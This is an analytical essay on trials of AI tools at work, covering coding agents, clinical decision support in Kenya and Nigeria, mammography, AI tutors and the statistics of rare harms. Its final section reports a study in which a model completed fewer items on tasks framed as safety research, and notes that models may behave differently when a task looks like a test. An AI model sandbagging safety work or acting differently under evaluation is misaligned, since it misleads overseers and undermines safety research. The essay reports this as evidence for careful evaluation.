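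Companies choose when to adopt a tool, so this study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. A company might buy coding agents just as it starts an ambitious project that would have strained its reviewers anyway. Still, the study covers reviewers' work, which trials with individual developers mostly miss. Becker and colleagues counted the time a developer spent on changes the reviewer had asked for, but not the reviewer's own time. If AI saves a developer an hour but adds 40 minutes to a colleague's review, a study that counts only the developer's time will overstate the company's gain threefold.

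Measuring time also misses differences in quality. In METR's follow-up, some developers said their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If a developer writes better tests in the same amount of time, the main measure shows no gain.

### Whether the decisions had consequences

Only the Kenyan officers and the programmers made decisions that took effect. The fraud analysts judged old orders, the Oxford participants role-played, the Nigerian clinics did not carry out the health workers' plans, and no client received the students' memos.

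The cases don't support low stakes as an explanation for disappointing results, although people who risk nothing may not read the advice carefully. Neither case with real consequences showed a clear benefit, and the most favourable result came from students who risked only a grade in an experiment. Six studies of different tools can't settle the matter, but they give little reason to think that higher stakes would have improved the other results.

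Real consequences also limit what researchers can test. A patient can receive only one treatment, so Abaluck and colleagues could compare two plans for the same patient only because a physician provided the actual care. Agweyu and colleagues had to leave out anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral. This was sensible, but a wrong suggestion could be especially dangerous for those patients. In METR's follow-up, the developers themselves narrowed the sample by holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

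A trial in ordinary work can include fewer difficult cases than a trial with vignettes, because researchers can write as many vignettes about brain haemorrhages as they like. An organisation that cares most about rare emergencies may therefore learn more from vignettes, even though it learns less about how its staff behave on a normal day.

### What users said and what researchers measured

In five of the cases, users' opinions can be set beside measured results:

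| Case | What users said | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | They were sure of their decision over 10 points more often with explanations | No significant change in accuracy or regret |
| Chatbots | GPT-4o users were readier than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes | They chose the right service no more often and named relevant conditions less often |
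| Kenya | All 36 officers who replied said their care had improved | Fewer errors in the records; in the later trial, no significant change in treatment failure |
| Nigeria | The advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits | Little or no improvement, according to on-site physicians |
| Programming | AI had cut their time by 20% | Tasks took 19% longer |

In every case, users' opinions were more favourable than the main measurement. The size of the gap is hard to compare across cases because only the programmers gave their opinion in the same units as the measurement, and they were off by 39 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, so the 39-point error can't be used to correct survey figures from other workplaces.

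The programmers had never done the same task both with and without AI, so they had to guess the difference. Similarly, the health workers in Nigeria could see that the advice had changed their plan, but they couldn't see the physician's plan, so they couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement. When they left the study, 18 of 19 said they felt more confident in their decisions with the model's support, and 17 said they trusted its advice.

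This suggests asking users about things they can observe. Vyonne Njeri's account of the baby's heart defect, which Michigan Public (2026) also carried, is fairly good evidence that the tool helped once, because the alert left a record and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. It is not evidence about the average visit. A clinic could collect such cases systematically, provided it also collected those in which an alert misled an officer.

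The Oxford participants judged their own answers roughly fairly. They were more confident when they had chosen the right service than when they had chosen the wrong one. GPT-4o and Llama 3 users were about as confident as the control group, and Command R+ users were less confident. The GPT-4o group did, however, judge the technology too favourably.

The same caution applies to more recent surveys of programmers and researchers. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. At the median, they reported working three times as fast with AI, but reported an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the wording. They also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, during the period when Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown, though in different people and with a different measure.

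METR also examined the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the gap found in the 2025 trial.

Users' opinions still matter for other purposes. People won't use a tool they dislike, and the median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. The question was hypothetical and METR had to estimate the salaries, but an answer this high suggests that people get something they value from AI, perhaps less tedious work. An employer might reasonably pay for that benefit, though it shouldn't be counted as higher output.

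### Breast screening

Breast screening is an exception to the mostly disappointing results above. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and most of the low-risk mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two.

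Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, without raising more false alarms. In interim results, those using AI had done 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Suppose the control group had 100 cancers, of which radiologists found about 74 at screening and doctors found 26 between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer of these interval cancers, which would be about 23. If these 23 are the 19.5% of cancers that screening missed, radiologists must have found about 95 at screening. AI therefore led to about 21 more cancers found at screening but only about three fewer between screenings.

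The other 18 or so may be cancers that AI caught years early, which could save lives. Some may also be slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman, so finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. The next rounds of screening will help tell these apart, because cancers caught early should be missing from later results. Even a trial of this size does not directly measure the final goal, which is fewer deaths without needless treatment.

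An earlier generation of software shows why the trial was worth doing. Computer-aided detection marked suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to check. The US regulator approved it in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002, and it spread quickly. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) later compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and the software improved none of the other measures either.

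Both generations of software had done well on stored mammograms before large studies tested them in practice. A hospital that relied on the earlier tests would have been right about the newer software but wrong about the older one. The study of the older software wasn't randomised, so differences between clinics could have hidden a small benefit. By the time of that study, American clinics had been paying for the older software for more than a decade.

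Mammography also differs from the six cases in that the software receives the same image as the radiologist. This may have helped, because nobody has to describe a symptom or decide what to mention. The chatbots and the Nigerian model could work only with what a person had written down. Screening also repeats one narrow task many thousands of times, and programmes already track later cancers. A trial of 106,000 people would be much harder to arrange for an assistant that answers any question a doctor might ask.

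### AI tutors in three settings

Results from randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 ranged from a large gain to a loss. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. In *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), 18 middle schools in Tennessee used the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 instructors at an American university, where access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course.

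A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of classmates, while a loss of 0.37 would leave that student ahead of only about 36%. A university that adopted a tutor because of the Sierra Leone result could have harmed its students.

The trials differed in the tutor, the students' age, the subject and the measure, so they don't isolate the effect of the setting. How students came to use the tutor probably explains part of the difference in results. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while students in Tennessee seldom opened the tutor, so even a very good one couldn't have changed much there. If one student in ten uses a tutor and gains 0.26 standard deviations, the average gain for the class is 0.026.

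Access alone also made little difference at Penda before the coaching began, or among Pakistani judges who hadn't taken the course on JudgeGPT. The trials in which such tools helped tested the software together with the training and encouragement that users received.

Low use can't explain the fall in grades at the university. Students may have let the tutor do work they would otherwise have learned from, but a difference in final grades can't confirm this. Separate results for homework and supervised exams would help. If students with the tutor did better on homework but worse on exams, overreliance would be the likely cause.

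### Harms too rare for the trial to show

Agweyu and colleagues report that reviewers attributed no serious harm to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients whose officers had it. This doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If each patient has a probability p of suffering such a harm, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

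(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When no harm is observed among n patients, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n for the rate of harm. For 4,693 patients, that limit is 0.064%, or about 1 in 1,560. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day, so a harm at that rate would occur more than 200 times a year. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would require observing no attributable harm among about 30,000 patients seen with the tool.

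The limit is much weaker for smaller groups. Only 64 of the patients with the tool were over 55, so the rule allows a rate of up to about 1 in 21 for them. For the 260 babies under one year old, it allows up to about 1 in 87. The trial didn't include patients who needed emergency care, so it sets no limit for them.

The rule of three also depends on reviewers recognising harmful advice. When Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, its quality team audited 100 random visits and rated the model's advice in 99 of them. The team found no unsafe advice, which by the rule suggests a rate below about 3%. The later review of 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. At that rate, only about one in 3,000 random samples of 99 visits would contain no harmful recommendations. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at different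 kinds of visit, and the rule cannot correct for either difference.

Harm through omission is especially easy to miss. If the model gives a dangerous plan a green tick and the patient ends up in hospital, a reviewer may well blame the illness or the officer rather than the model.

### Who gains and who loses

A favourable average can also hide a group that does worse. Suppose treatment normally fails for 2% of patients. A tool reduces this to 1.5% for nine patients in ten but raises it to 4% for the rest, perhaps because the model has little information about their condition. The overall rate falls to 1.75%, so a large enough trial would show a benefit even though the tool doubled the risk for one patient in ten.

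Agweyu and colleagues looked for differences by sex, age, time of day and day of the week, and found none. This is only slightly reassuring, because detecting a difference between two halves of a trial takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and this trial was already too small to detect a moderate overall effect. There may also be differences by a condition that nobody thought to check.

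One result in the trial may reflect such a loss. Officers with the tool classified 50% of the patients they assessed as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it, a statistically significant difference. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had moved some patients from "at risk" to "already diabetic". However, the trial counted 32 diabetes diagnoses with the tool and 33 without it, which gives this explanation little support unless those counts exclude patients with an existing diagnosis. Chance is another possibility, because the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number.

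An average can hide a benefit too. In Nigeria, the share of plans that physicians considered exceptionally harmful fell by about one percentage point, from 2.9%. The evidence is weak, but if the fall is real, the advice removed about a third of the worst plans while most patients' plans were no better. A clinic might value that, but a measure that counts every error equally would barely change.

### The same system in the trial and afterwards

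A trial predicts later results only if the system keeps behaving as it did in the trial. Developers replace models, as they did repeatedly with the coding tools, and even an unchanged model may behave differently depending on the apparent purpose of its task. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when a coding task was framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when a matched task was framed as capabilities research.

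Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving the model the same input in the trial as in ordinary use. The Kenyan trial came close, because the software sent the model the notes that officers were already writing for their patients. A vignette is easier to recognise as a test, since few real patients begin by listing their symptoms, habits and medical history in order.
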